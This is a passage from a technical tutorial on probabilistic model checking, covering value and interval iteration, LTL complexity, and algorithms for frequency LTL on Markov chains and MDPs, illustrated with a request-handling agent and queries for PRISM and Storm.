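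x(s) = maxₐ Σ Δ′(s, a)(s′) · x(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

These equations have exactly one solution. For F G ¬dropped, the quiet zone has value 1 and the busy zone has value 0. The start state has value max(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7, which the agent achieves by docking left.

The probability of satisfying ¬dropped U served also depends on the choice between quick and careful. "Served" has value 1 if no drop came before it, and "dropped" and "quiet" have value 0, so x(request) = max(0.8, 0.95) = 0.95. The idle state has the same value because a request eventually arrives with probability 1. From the start, docking left gives 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and docking right gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the maximum is 0.57.

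A linear program can find the solution even though the equations contain a maximum. It replaces each equation by one inequality per action and minimises the sum of the unknowns. For the example, it minimises x(start) + x(idle) + x(request) subject to

- x(start) ≥ 0.3 · x(idle) and x(start) ≥ 0.6 · x(idle),
- x(idle) ≥ 0.1 · x(request) + 0.9 · x(idle),
- x(request) ≥ 0.8 and x(request) ≥ 0.95.

The inequalities make each value at least as large as the result of every action, and the minimisation makes each value as small as the inequalities allow. The solution is 0.57, 0.95 and 0.95. In theory, linear programming is the best method because it is exact and takes polynomial time. But *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that linear programming often performs worse than other methods once a system has more than a few thousand states.

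Value iteration is the usual alternative. It sets all unknown values to 0 and repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the current values of its successors. After n rounds, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps. For ¬dropped U served, the value of the start state is 0.325 after 10 rounds, 0.566 after 50 and 0.56998 after 100. The values rise towards the correct ones but may never reach them exactly.

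### The minimum, and what each number answers

Under any strategy, the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1. The strategy that makes ¬φ most likely therefore makes φ least likely, and

Pmin(φ) = 1 − Pmax(¬φ).

The negation of "eventually no more drops" is G F dropped, "drops never end". We can reuse the earlier two-state automaton with the opposite acceptance condition, so that it accepts a run if "bad" recurs forever. The accepting end components are now those of the busy zone. The highest probability with which an agent can reach them is 0.6, by docking right, so the minimum probability of F G ¬dropped is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

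| Formula | Minimum | Trained policy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F G ¬dropped, from start | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| G ¬dropped, from start | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ¬dropped U served, from start | 0.24 | 0.267 | 0.57 |
| F G ¬dropped, from idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G ¬dropped, from idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬dropped U served, from idle | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Every strategy satisfies the formula with at least the minimum probability. If an operator requires F G ¬dropped with probability at least 0.4, any policy passes, and nobody has to examine the network. The maximum is the highest probability that any strategy can achieve. If the operator requires 0.8, no policy can pass and further training won't help, so the operator has to change the environment or give the agent better actions. A requirement of 0.6 lies between the minimum and maximum, so whether it is met depends on the policy, which the operator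 has to check directly.

For an undesirable event, the worst case is the maximum probability rather than the minimum. The probability of ever dropping a request is at most 0.6 whatever the agent does.

Two formulas may reach their maximum probabilities under different strategies. Docking left gives F G ¬dropped its maximum of 0.7 but limits ¬dropped U served to 0.285. Docking right allows ¬dropped U served to reach 0.57 but lowers F G ¬dropped to 0.4. A designer who wants both properties therefore cannot assume that one strategy achieves both maxima.

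As in the Monty Hall game, an agent that sees less than the full state may be unable to achieve the maximum probability. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. In one variant, some of the fruit is stolen before the game begins. Players who can see how much is left on each tree win with probability up to 0.666, and players who cannot see it win with probability up to 0.660. The minimum probability is still guaranteed for an agent with limited sight, provided that the MDP describes the environment correctly, because the agent follows one of the strategies over which the minimum is taken.

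### When value iteration may stop

Value iteration needs a rule for when to stop. For many years, model checkers stopped as soon as two successive rounds gave nearly the same values. This rule is unsafe because the values may be rising very slowly and still be far from correct.

Suppose a request arrived in the busy zone with probability one in ten million per step. The probability of serving a request before dropping any would still be 0.95 from the idle state, since a request would come eventually. In the second round, value iteration would raise the idle state's value from 0 to about 10⁻⁷. A rule that stops once no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶ would end the computation there, with an error of about 0.95.

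*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of small models that cause similar errors. Two chains of n states lead away from a common start, one towards a goal and one towards a dead end. In each state the player can either try to move one step further, which half the time sends the player back to the start, or jump straight to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. The correct minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching the goal are 1/3 and 2/3. For n = 20, ordinary value iteration in Storm and in a second model checker, mcsta, returned 0.247 and 0.500.

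Interval iteration solves the problem by computing a second sequence of values that starts at 1 and falls. The correct value always lies between the two sequences, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough. After 50 rounds, the start state's value for ¬dropped U served is known to lie between 0.5664 and 0.5702.

However, the falling sequence can get stuck in an end component. If an agent can walk back and forth between two rooms, each room can keep the value 1 because the other one has it, even if neither offers a good chance of reaching the target. Tools therefore merge each maximal end component into a single state beforehand, which is harmless because all its states have the same maximum probability of reaching the target. Sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration also guarantee a chosen precision. The optimistic variant runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper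 bound from the result and then checks the guess.

Methods that are exact in theory can give wrong results because computers round numbers. On the same family of models, Hartmanns and colleagues tested nine linear-programming solvers that use ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their errors exceeded 0.01 once the chains were longer than 18 to 34 states, depending on the solver. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it, failed on chains longer than 20 states. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer.

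Rounding can also push the bounds of interval iteration past the true value. *Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration* (2025) addresses this with a version for mcsta whose correctness proof covers the floating-point code. Earlier work verified mcsta's algorithms for strongly connected components and maximal end components.

Current tools still use value iteration by default. According to PRISM's manual page *Solution methods and options*, PRISM stops when the relative difference between successive values is below 10⁻⁶, and it reports an error if it hasn't converged within 10,000 iterations. Users can select interval iteration, policy iteration or linear programming instead. Storm's default precision is also 10⁻⁶, and Volk and colleagues show how to switch methods.

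On the full orchard game of Hartmanns and colleagues, which has about 22,500 states, value iteration, policy iteration and optimistic value iteration all gave a winning probability of 0.63136. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration 0.018 and policy iteration 0.24. Relaxing the precision to 0.1 lowered the answer to 0.582. For a model of this size, a guaranteed result takes almost no extra time, and Hartmanns and colleagues consider either form of value iteration a sensible default. A guarantee matters most when the requirement is close to the true value. For example, the statement Pmax(¬dropped U served) ≥ 0.57 is true, but ordinary value iteration stops just below 0.57 and would report it as false.

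### The cost of long formulas

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the deterministic automaton can be that large. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because model checking LTL on MDPs is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

Kini and Viswanathan show how the complexity depends on the operators in the formula. They consider formulas that negate only atomic propositions, and all Boolean combinations of such formulas. Each entry below is the exact complexity class.

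| Operators | Can some strategy reach a given probability? | Can some strategy exceed probability 0? |
|---|---|---|
| F, and | polynomial memory (PSPACE) | NP |
| F, and, or | exponential memory (EXPSPACE) | NP |
| F, G, and, or | doubly exponential time (2EXPTIME) | NP |
| F, X, and | exponential time (EXPTIME) | exponential time |
| F, X, and, or | exponential memory | exponential time |
| F, G, X, and, or | doubly exponential time | exponential time |

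For the fragment with only F and "and", the automaton can be exponentially large, but every path that repeats no state is short. An algorithm can therefore explore the product one path at a time without storing all of it.

The problems in the middle column are just as hard when the given probability is 1, so their high complexity does not come from arithmetic with probabilities. Kini and Viswanathan prove this by taking two-player games and replacing one player with random moves. In these games, any play that the remaining player loses is lost after finitely many moves. Random moves produce such a losing sequence with positive probability, so a strategy wins with probability 1 only if it wins against every opponent.

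The worst case seldom matters for short requirements. Even the formula with 99 terms that forbids two drops within 100 steps needs an automaton of only about 100 states, which counts the steps since the last drop. But allowing up to five drops in any 100 steps takes tens of millions of states, because the automaton has to store the positions of the last five drops.

### What a threshold on the probability limits

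In the busy zone, "never a drop" and "eventually no more drops" have probability 0 under every strategy, so no threshold on these probabilities can separate a careful agent from a careless one. Both agents fail any threshold above 0 and pass a threshold of 0.

From the start state, a probability threshold separates policies only by how they dock. The requirement P(G ¬dropped) ≥ 0.7 allows at most three runs in ten to contain a drop, but doesn't limit the number of drops in those three. Every agent that docks left meets it, whether it handles requests carefully or quickly. A limit on how often failures occur within a single run has to be part of the formula itself, as it is with the frequency operator.

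## Checking one trained policy against a frequency bound

Fixing the trained policy turns the agent's MDP into a Markov chain, provided the model of the environment leaves no other choices open. Forejt and Krčál proved that on a Markov chain, computing the probability of a frequency LTL formula has the same complexity as for an ordinary LTL formula. Their result covers the whole logic, including negated and nested frequency operators and "until" inside a frequency operator.

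No such method existed four years earlier, when *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* gave an exact algorithm only for a fragment in which every temporal operator carries its own probability bound. For formulas that combine temporal operators freely, as LTL does, it offered only statistical estimates, and only if the formulas had time limits. The obstacle was that LTL model checking translates the formula into an automaton, and an ordinary finite automaton cannot measure frequencies. Forejt and Krčál's algorithm avoids this problem by removing the frequency operators from the formula before translating it.

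### The algorithm

The algorithm starts with an innermost frequency subformula G^p φ, so that φ itself is plain LTL. It then takes five steps:

1. Find the closed components of the chain and solve the balance equations in each, which gives the long-run share x(s) of every state s.
2. For every state s in a closed component, compute P_s(φ), the probability that a run from s satisfies φ.
3. For each closed component C, compute the weighted sum f(C) = Σ x(s) · P_s(φ) over the states s in C.
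4. If f(C) ≥ p, the component passes. Give all its states a new label, "pass".
5. Replace G^p φ in the formula by F pass, "eventually in a component that passes".

The algorithm repeats these steps for each remaining frequency operator in turn, using a fresh label each time. An ordinary LTL computation then gives the probability from the start state.

The replacement works because, on almost every run that enters C, the fraction of positions that satisfy φ converges to f(C), regardless of the steps before the run enters C. Therefore, apart from a set of probability 0, either all these runs satisfy G^p φ or none do. Because the fraction converges, the algorithm can treat G_inf^p and G_sup^p alike. The replacement also works under negation, where ¬G^p φ becomes ¬F pass.

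For a limit on drops per step, φ is ¬dropped. P_s(φ) is 0 in the "dropped" state and 1 everywhere else, so the weighted sum is the share of time spent outside "dropped". For the trained policy, this share is 1 in the quiet zone and 1 − 0.11/12 ≈ 0.9908 in the busy zone. Both zones meet a bound of 99%, so G^0.99 ¬dropped has probability 1. Only the quiet zone meets a bound of 99.5%, and the agent reaches it with probability 0.7, so G^0.995 ¬dropped has probability 0.7. As the bound p rises past about 0.9908, the probability falls directly from 1 to 0.7.

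After the replacement, a formula can combine frequency requirements with ordinary ones. Suppose an operator accepts an agent that either keeps its drops within 0.5% of steps or serves its first request. The formula G^0.995 ¬dropped ∨ (¬dropped U served) becomes F pass ∨ (¬dropped U served). Runs in the quiet zone have probability 0.7 and satisfy the first part. Runs in the busy zone can satisfy only the second part, which adds 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.267, for a total of 0.967. Treating the two requirements as independent would give 0.7 + 0.267 − 0.7 × 0.267 ≈ 0.78, which is wrong because the zone affects both.

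### "Until" inside a frequency operator

When φ concerns the future, the probabilities in the weighted sum can lie strictly between 0 and 1. The formula ¬dropped U served holds at a position in the busy zone if the next outcome, counting any at the position itself, is a success. Under the trained policy, this has probability 0.89 from "idle" and from "request", 1 from "served", and 0 from "dropped".

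| State | Share of time | Probability of ¬dropped U served | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 10/12 | 0.89 | 0.7417 |
| request | 1/12 | 0.89 | 0.0742 |
| served | 0.89/12 | 1 | 0.0742 |
| dropped | 0.11/12 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 1 | | 0.89 |

In the long run, the next outcome is therefore a success at 89% of positions in the busy zone.

Baier and colleagues use the same weighted sum in *Long-run Satisfaction of Path Properties* and give a second way to compute it. One can choose a reference state in the component, add up the values P_s(φ) over the states the chain visits before it returns there, and divide the average total by the average number of steps until the return. Starting from "request", the total includes 0.89 for the request itself, 0.89 on average for the outcome, and 0.89 for each idle step. There are ten idle steps on average, so the average total is 10.68 over an average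 of 12 steps, and 10.68/12 is again 0.89.

This 0.89 is also the agent's success rate per request, so here the frequency operator can express a limit on failures per request without any conversion to steps. The operator who tolerates 15% dropped requests could try G^0.85 (¬dropped U served). But this formula has a probability of only 0.3, because "until" requires an eventual success and the quiet zone has no requests. Adding "or no drop ever comes" inside the frequency operator fixes this:

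G^0.85 ((¬dropped U served) ∨ G ¬dropped).

The weighted sum is now 1 in the quiet zone and still 0.89 in the busy zone, so the trained policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent that docks left and always acts quickly has a sum of 0.8 in the busy zone and satisfies the formula with probability 0.7.

The two rates agree because the length of the wait before a request does not affect how the agent handles it. Each position counts once, so a request counts more the longer the wait before it. Suppose half of all requests come after lulls, with 20 positions from one outcome to the next, and the agent serves all of them. The other half come in quick succession, with 2 positions each, and the agent drops 30% of them. It then drops 15% of all requests, but the next outcome is a success at (20 + 2 × 0.7)/22 ≈ 97% of positions.

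For a fixed policy, it is more reliable to compare two long-run shares, x(dropped) and x(request), within each closed component. The agent drops at most 15% of requests if x(dropped) ≤ 0.15 · x(request). Under the trained policy, x(dropped) is 0.0092 in the busy zone and 0.15 · x(request) is 0.0125, so the condition holds. It also holds in the quiet zone, where both values are 0. Unlike a fixed limit on drops per step, this comparison remains correct if the policy influences how often requests arrive, because the shares come from the chain that the policy produces. As before, the last step is to label the components that pass and compute the probability of reaching one.

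### Why the weighted sum needs a proof

The ergodic theorem gives the long-run frequency of ¬dropped, which depends only on the current state. Whether ¬dropped U served holds at a position depends on later states, and neighbouring positions share much of their future. In the busy zone, the positions after one outcome, up to and including the next, either all satisfy the formula or all fail it, and there are 12 of them on average. The usual law of large numbers assumes independent trials, so it does not apply directly.

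Correlation between positions can make the fraction of positions where a formula holds differ from the formula's probability. For example, G F dropped has probability 0.3 from the start state, but on any single run it holds at every position or at none, so the fraction is 1 or 0. The algorithm avoids this case by treating each closed component separately, but the proof still has to show that correlations within a component fade quickly enough.

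For a formula with limited lookahead, such as X X served, one can build a larger chain whose states are triples of successive states and apply the ergodic theorem to it. "Until" has no limit on its lookahead, so no fixed number of successive states is enough.

One way to complete the proof is to separate what the current state predicts from what happens later. Let Yᵢ be 1 if φ holds at position i and 0 if it does not, and let Dᵢ = Yᵢ − P_{sᵢ}(φ), where sᵢ is the state at position i. Then

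(1/n) Σ Yᵢ = (1/n) Σ P_{sᵢ}(φ) + (1/n) Σ Dᵢ.

The terms of the first sum on the right depend only on the current state, so by the ergodic theorem their average converges to f(C). We still have to show that the average of the deviations Dᵢ converges to 0.

Whatever happened before position i, the expected value of Dᵢ is 0, because P_{sᵢ}(φ) is the probability that φ holds from there. If the run up to a later position j has already settled whether φ holds at i, then Dᵢ is a known number at that point while Dⱼ still has expected value 0, so their product also has expected value 0. Only runs on which φ at i is still unsettled at j can contribute to a correlation. In a finite chain, the probability of such runs shrinks exponentially with j − i. This follows from combining the chain with a deterministic automaton for φ that starts reading the run at position i. Once the run enters a closed component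 of the combined chain, whether φ holds at i is settled with probability 1, and the probability of not having entered one after k steps falls exponentially in k. In the busy zone, the probability that it is still unsettled k steps after an idle position whether the next outcome is a success is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹.

The expected products of all pairs Dᵢ and Dⱼ among the first n positions therefore add up to at most a constant times n, so the variance of the average (1/n) Σ Dᵢ is at most a constant divided by n. By Chebyshev's inequality, for any ε > 0, the probability that this average exceeds ε in absolute value is also at most a constant divided by n. These probabilities have a finite sum over the square numbers n = 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., so with probability 1 the average exceeds ε in absolute value at only finitely many squares. Between neighbouring squares the average can change only slightly, because no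 Dᵢ exceeds 1 in absolute value. The average therefore converges to 0 on almost every run.

Correlation between positions doesn't change the limit, but it makes the fraction converge more slowly. In the busy zone, the variance of the fraction is about 19.5 times what it would be if positions were independent, so over 1,000 steps the standard deviation is 4.4 percentage points instead of 1.0.

### The cost

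For each frequency operator, the algorithm solves the balance equations and adds up the weighted sums once, which takes polynomial time. Most of the computation goes into the LTL probabilities P_s(φ). Computing such probabilities on MDPs can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whereas on Markov chains polynomial memory is enough.

Unambiguous automata are a practical way to benefit from this. They may make choices, but for every infinite word at most one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. *Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (Baier, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that computes the probability of acceptance in time polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the automaton. Translating an LTL formula into an unambiguous automaton increases its size at most exponentially, compared with doubly exponentially for a deterministic automaton. One of the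 paper's examples is the property that b eventually occurs and that a occurs exactly k steps before the first b. An unambiguous automaton needs k + 1 states for this and a deterministic one needs at least 2ᵏ, which for k = 20 means 21 states compared with more than a million.

The automaton from the previous section that guesses "quiet" or "idle" shows why this works for chains. In a Markov chain, no strategy has to commit to one guess. The two guesses accept different runs, so their probabilities add up to the correct value, 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

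In the equations for a deterministic automaton, every state in an accepting closed component of the product has the value 1. An unambiguous automaton may split this probability among several guesses, so individual values can be lower. The algorithm therefore finds a set of states in the component whose values must sum to 1 and adds this as an equation. Earlier papers also claimed polynomial-time methods for unambiguous automata, but these methods shared a fundamental error. Baier, Kiefer and colleagues implemented their algorithm as an extension of PRISM and tested it on a model of a communication protocol that resends lost messages a limited number of times.

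### Carrying it out with existing model checkers

The manual of PRISM 4.11 lists the path operators "next", "until", "eventually", "always", "weak until" and "release", but no frequency operator. A user can still carry out the algorithm by combining other queries. For Markov chains, PRISM supports the steady-state operator S, and `S=? [ "dropped" ]` computes the long-run share of time spent in "dropped".

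From the start state, this query gives 0.275%, the average over both zones. The test `S<=0.005 [ "dropped" ]` is therefore true at the start, although 30% of runs exceed half a percent. PRISM can evaluate the test in every state, however, and use the result inside a temporal formula:

`"within": S<=0.005 [ "dropped" ];`

`P=? [ F G "within" ];`

The test is true in the start state and the quiet zone, and false throughout the busy zone. A run that enters the busy zone therefore never passes the test again, so the second query gives the correct probability, 0.7. Without the G, `F "within"` would give 1, because the start state already passes the test.

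If the inner formula depends on future states, the user first computes its probability in every state with the query `filter(printall, P=? [ !"dropped" U "served" ])`. The user then enters these values into the model as state rewards, in a structure named, for example, "next". The property `R{"next"}>=0.85 [ S ]` checks whether the long-run average reward, which is the weighted sum, is at least 0.85. Placing this property inside `F G` as before gives the probability of G^0.85 (¬dropped U served), which is 0.3.

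Version 1.13.0 of the model checker Storm, released in May 2026, also supports both LTL and long-run average rewards (`LRA` in its property language). Through its Python interface, which Volk and colleagues demonstrate, users can write a script that copies the probabilities into the rewards.

A tiny rounding error in a weighted sum can change whether a whole component passes. An agent that docks left and is careful with a random third of its requests has a drop rate exactly at the 15% limit, so it satisfies G^0.9875 ¬dropped with probability 1. If rounding pushed the computed share of drop-free steps just below 98.75%, the computed probability would be 0.7 instead of 1. When a sum lies very close to the bound, it is safer to repeat the calculation in exact arithmetic.

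In *Rabinizer 4*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues present a tool set that accepts frequency operators directly. One program translates frequency formulas into automata with mean-payoff conditions, and a modified version of PRISM checks Markov chains and MDPs against these automata. In 2018 they knew of no other implementation for any logic with frequencies. The translation program accepts only the restricted logic, without "until" inside "always" or inside a frequency operator. The tools can therefore check G^0.995 ¬dropped but not G^0.85 (¬dropped U served), even though the Markov chain algorithm handles both. Křetínský and colleagues were working with PRISM's developers to merge their features into the public release, but the current manual does not mention frequency LTL.

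### When the method applies

The chain must have finitely many states. If the queue had no length limit and requests arrived faster than the agent served them, the queue would grow forever and no state would have a positive long-run share of the time. Even if the arrival and service rates were equal, the queue could return to every length with probability 1 while the share of time spent at each length approached zero. A modeller can avoid both problems by limiting the queue, for example to 100 requests, and counting any request that arrives when it is full as dropped.

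The check also requires knowing the transition probabilities, because the frequency of drops depends on their exact values. The trained policy keeps drops within 1% of steps because a request arrives with probability 0.1 per idle step. If that probability rose above 1/9, the agent would drop requests at more than 1% of steps in the busy zone, and the probability of G^0.99 ¬dropped would fall from 1 to 0.7. The probability of ¬dropped U served would stay at 89%, because it does not depend on how often requests arrive.

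If the policy has memory, the memory must be finite and form part of the state. For example, an agent that handles requests in a fixed cycle, three carefully and then two quickly, can be at any of five places in the cycle, so the four states of the busy zone become twenty. The next request succeeds with probability 0.95 if handled carefully and 0.8 if handled quickly, and the weighted sum is 3/5 × 0.95 + 2/5 × 0.8 = 0.89, the same as for the trained policy. The agent from the second section that alternates between ever longer careful and quick blocks has no such finite description. For a neural network, building a finite chain is a separate task, and the guarantee applies only to that chain.

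Finally, every choice must be resolved, both the agent's and the environment's. The algorithm computes P_s(φ) once for each state and uses it at every visit. If any choices were open, the probability that the next outcome is a success could differ between visits, depending on later choices. This is why "until" is much harder to handle in MDPs.

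## Frequency bounds when some choices are still open

Fixing the trained policy settles the agent's choices, but the model may contain other open choices. A second agent or a human user may act in ways that can't be assigned probabilities. An attacker may alter what the policy observes and so change its actions. An abstraction that merges many states into one may leave several possible next-state distributions for the merged state. An operator may want to approve a set of policies in advance, such as every policy that docks left, so that a policy retrained within the set doesn't have to be checked again.

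If some choices are still open, the model remains an MDP, and a strategy is one way of resolving those choices. A verified requirement must hold under every strategy, so verification needs the minimum probability that the requirement is met. Forejt and Krčál, and also Forejt and colleagues, compute the maximum instead because they study controller synthesis, the search for a strategy that meets the requirement. Getting the minimum from their algorithms requires negating the formula first.

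Suppose an attacker can disguise any request so that the trained policy handles it quickly. The attacker can then choose whether the probability of a drop is 0.11 or 0.2 at each request. This lowers the probability of G^0.99 ¬dropped from 1 to a minimum of 0.7, because disguising every request raises drops to 1.67% of steps in the busy zone. Now suppose there is no attacker and an operator permits every policy that docks left and acts quickly with a probability of at most 0.4 at each request, whatever happened before. No such policy drops more than 11% of requests in the long run, so the minimum probability of G^0.99 ¬dropped is 1, and one computation covers infinitely many policies.

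### Two logics with algorithms

The Markov chain algorithm cannot compute such numbers in general, because when choices are open, a state no longer has a single satisfaction probability. Two algorithms for MDPs each cover part of frequency LTL. Forejt and Krčál allow only the frequency bound 1, and we call their fragment the bound-1 logic. Forejt and colleagues allow every bound but restrict "until", and we call this fragment the restricted logic.

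| | Bound-1 logic | Restricted logic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bounds | only G_inf^1 | any rational p, "at least" or "more than", limit inferior or superior |
| "Until" | anywhere | not inside G or a frequency operator |
| Negation | only directly before labels | only directly before labels, but most negated formulas have an equivalent in the logic |
| Result | maximum | maximum, and minimum if the negated formula has an equivalent in the logic |

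The drop limit G^0.99 ¬dropped belongs to the restricted logic. So does the full server specification of Forejt and colleagues, which uses "until" only at the start of a run, to distinguish load-balancers from workers. G^1 (¬dropped U served) belongs to the bound-1 logic, but G^0.85 (¬dropped U served) belongs to neither logic. Both algorithms take time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as for ordinary LTL.

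### The master automaton

For the restricted logic, Forejt and colleagues build a deterministic automaton and take its product with the MDP, as usual. The difference is that the acceptance condition can also require the long-run average of rewards attached to the automaton's states (the mean payoff) to reach a bound.

A deterministic automaton has to assign rewards as it reads, but whether a position satisfies φ may depend on later labels. An earlier translation by Tomita, Hiura and colleagues let the automaton guess whether it does, but in an MDP such guesses can give wrong probabilities. Forejt and colleagues instead delay the reward for each position until the labels determine whether that position satisfies φ. Delaying rewards by a few steps does not change the long-run average.

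Their automaton consists of a master and several slaves, which all read the labels in parallel. The master's state is itself a formula, the requirement that the rest of the run still has to meet. Take the requirement that an agent either keeps its drops within 0.5% of steps or serves its first request:

G^0.995 ¬dropped ∨ (¬dropped U served).

The master stays in this formula while it reads only "start", "quiet", "idle" or "request". If "served" comes first, the master moves to "true". If "dropped" comes first, only G^0.995 ¬dropped remains, and the master stays there for good.

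These moves follow from a few rewriting rules. Before reading a label, the master replaces F ψ with ψ ∨ X F ψ, G ψ with ψ ∧ X G ψ, and φ U ψ with ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)). It then substitutes "true" or "false" for each label name not under an X and removes one X from the remaining parts. A single position has no effect on a long-run frequency, so the master leaves frequency formulas unchanged and cannot decide a frequency bound by itself.

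### Slave automata and their tokens

A slave checks the formula inside one F, G or frequency operator at every position of the run. At each step it places a new token in its initial state and moves all earlier tokens according to the label it reads, so each token tracks the formula from one starting position. When a token reaches "true" or "false", the formula is decided for that position, and the slave removes the token at the next step. For a frequency operator, the reward at each step is the number of tokens that have just reached "true".

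The slave for G^0.99 (request → X served) is small. If a token's first label is anything but "request", the token goes straight to "true". If it is "request", the token waits for one more label, which has to be "served". A short stretch of a run in the busy zone gives:

| Label read | Tokens left waiting for "served" | Arrivals in "true" (reward) | Arrivals in "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
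| request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| served | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| idle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| request | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dropped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| idle | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards add up to 6 over seven steps, which matches the six positions that satisfy the inner formula. The only position that doesn't satisfy it is the second request, which the agent drops.

Some tokens reach a formula, such as F confirmed, that may remain unsettled after any finite number of labels. The slave stops the token there and treats the formula as an assumption for another slave to check. One truth value per formula is enough for the whole run, because the value eventually stops changing from one position to the next. F confirmed holds at every position if confirmations never end, and otherwise fails at every position after the last confirmation. A formula G ψ either holds from some position onward or never holds, and a frequency bound holds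 at all positions or at none.

The acceptance condition goes through every possible set of assumptions. For a given set, the slaves have to confirm each member:

- For F ψ, tokens must arrive in "true" infinitely often.
- For G ψ, tokens may arrive in "false" only finitely often.
- For a frequency operator, the average reward must meet the bound.

From some point on, the assumptions and the tokens of the slaves for "always" formulas must also together imply the master's formula. The automaton accepts a run if at least one set of assumptions meets these conditions. In the master's example, the automaton accepts every run that keeps within the bound by using the set containing G^0.995 ¬dropped, and every run on which the master reaches "true" by using the empty set.

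### Why the number of tokens stays finite

A slave does not unfold the F and G operators inside its formula, so each label it reads only removes an X or replaces a label name with a truth value. The formula that a token still has to satisfy therefore keeps shrinking. No token can return to a state it has left, so the slave's graph has no cycles except at the final states. If X operators are nested at most d deep in the formula, every token settles after at most d + 1 labels, and at most d + 1 unsettled tokens exist at any time. Finitely many automaton states can therefore store the token counts. In the table, d is 1, and the slave never holds more than the new token and one that is waiting.

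An "until" inside the frequency operator would create a cycle. For example, a token for ¬dropped U served stays in the same state while the agent is idle. Over 50 idle steps, 50 tokens would gather there, and all would succeed together when the agent next served a request. Idle periods have no maximum length, so no finite automaton could store the count. With a frequency bound of 1, the exact count matters less because nearly every token has to succeed anyway. This is one reason the bound-1 logic can allow "until" everywhere.

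### A linear program for each end component

For each set of assumptions, the algorithm finds maximal end components the same way as for a Rabin pair. A component passes if it contains the states that the run should visit infinitely often and some strategy achieves the required mean payoffs inside it. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is the highest probability of reaching a component that passes.

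Within an end component, the highest probability of meeting these conditions is either 0 or 1. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) shows for mean-payoff bounds that if some strategy succeeds with positive probability, then some state has a strategy that succeeds with probability 1. The agent can go to that state first from anywhere in the component, and a finite detour does not affect a long-run average.

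A linear program decides which of the two values applies. It has one unknown xₐ for each action a, the long-run share of steps at which the strategy takes that action. The shares must add up to 1, and each state must be entered as often as it is left. In the busy zone, let x(idle), x(dropped) and x(served) be the shares of steps spent waiting in these three states, and let x(quick) and x(careful) be the shares of the two ways to handle a request. The constraints are

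- x(idle) = 0.9 · x(idle) + x(dropped) + x(served),
- x(quick) + x(careful) = 0.1 · x(idle),
- x(dropped) = 0.2 · x(quick) + 0.05 · x(careful),
- x(served) = 0.8 · x(quick) + 0.95 · x(careful),
- x(idle) + x(quick) + x(careful) + x(dropped) + x(served) = 1,
- x(dropped) ≤ 0.01.

The equations give x(quick) + x(careful) = 1/12, the share of time spent on requests. Substituting this into the drop limit gives 0.15 · x(quick) ≤ 0.01 − 0.05/12, so x(quick) can be at most 0.0389. Dividing by 1/12 shows that the agent may act quickly on at most 46.7% of requests, or 7 in 15. Any solution gives a strategy that takes each action with a probability proportional to its share. An agent that acts quickly with probability 7/15 at each request meets the 1% drop limit exactly in the long run.

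The same number determines how much interference the trained policy can withstand. The policy acts quickly on 40% of requests. If an attacker can disguise a share b of all requests, the share the policy acts on quickly rises to b + 0.4 · (1 − b), which stays within 7/15 as long as b is at most 1/9. An attacker who can disguise one request in nine therefore cannot break the 1% limit, whatever the timing, provided the policy treats all requests alike.

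With all choices open again, including the docking, the probabilities of G^p ¬dropped depend on p as follows.

| Required share p of drop-free steps | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| up to 98.33% | 1 | 1 |
| above 98.33%, up to 99.58% | 0.4 | 1 |
| above 99.58% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The bound of 99% falls in the middle row. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is 1, because an agent that always acts carefully satisfies it in both zones. The minimum is 0.4, when the agent docks right and always acts quickly. For bounds above 99.58%, even an agent that always acts carefully fails in the busy zone, so only runs in the quiet zone satisfy the formula.

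The same method solves the master's example. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is 1, since always acting carefully keeps drops at 0.42% of steps. The agent reaches the minimum by docking right and always acting quickly. A run then violates the formula only if it enters the busy zone and begins with a drop, which has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the minimum is 0.88. The trained policy's probability, 0.967, lies between these bounds.

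### Several bounds at once

A formula may contain several frequency bounds, and they may conflict. Suppose quick handling saves energy, so the designer labels those steps "quick" and requires them to make up at least 4% of all steps. An agent in the busy zone can meet either this bound or a 1% limit on drops, but not both, because the drop limit caps quick steps at 3.89%. The linear program detects the conflict because both bounds constrain the same unknowns. If the designer lowers the requirement to 3%, the program has a solution, and the maximum probability of meeting both bounds rises to 0.6. It can't be higher because runs in the quiet zone contain no quick steps.

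Bounds on limits superior need a different treatment. Consider

G_sup^0.995 ¬dropped ∧ G_sup^0.016 dropped.

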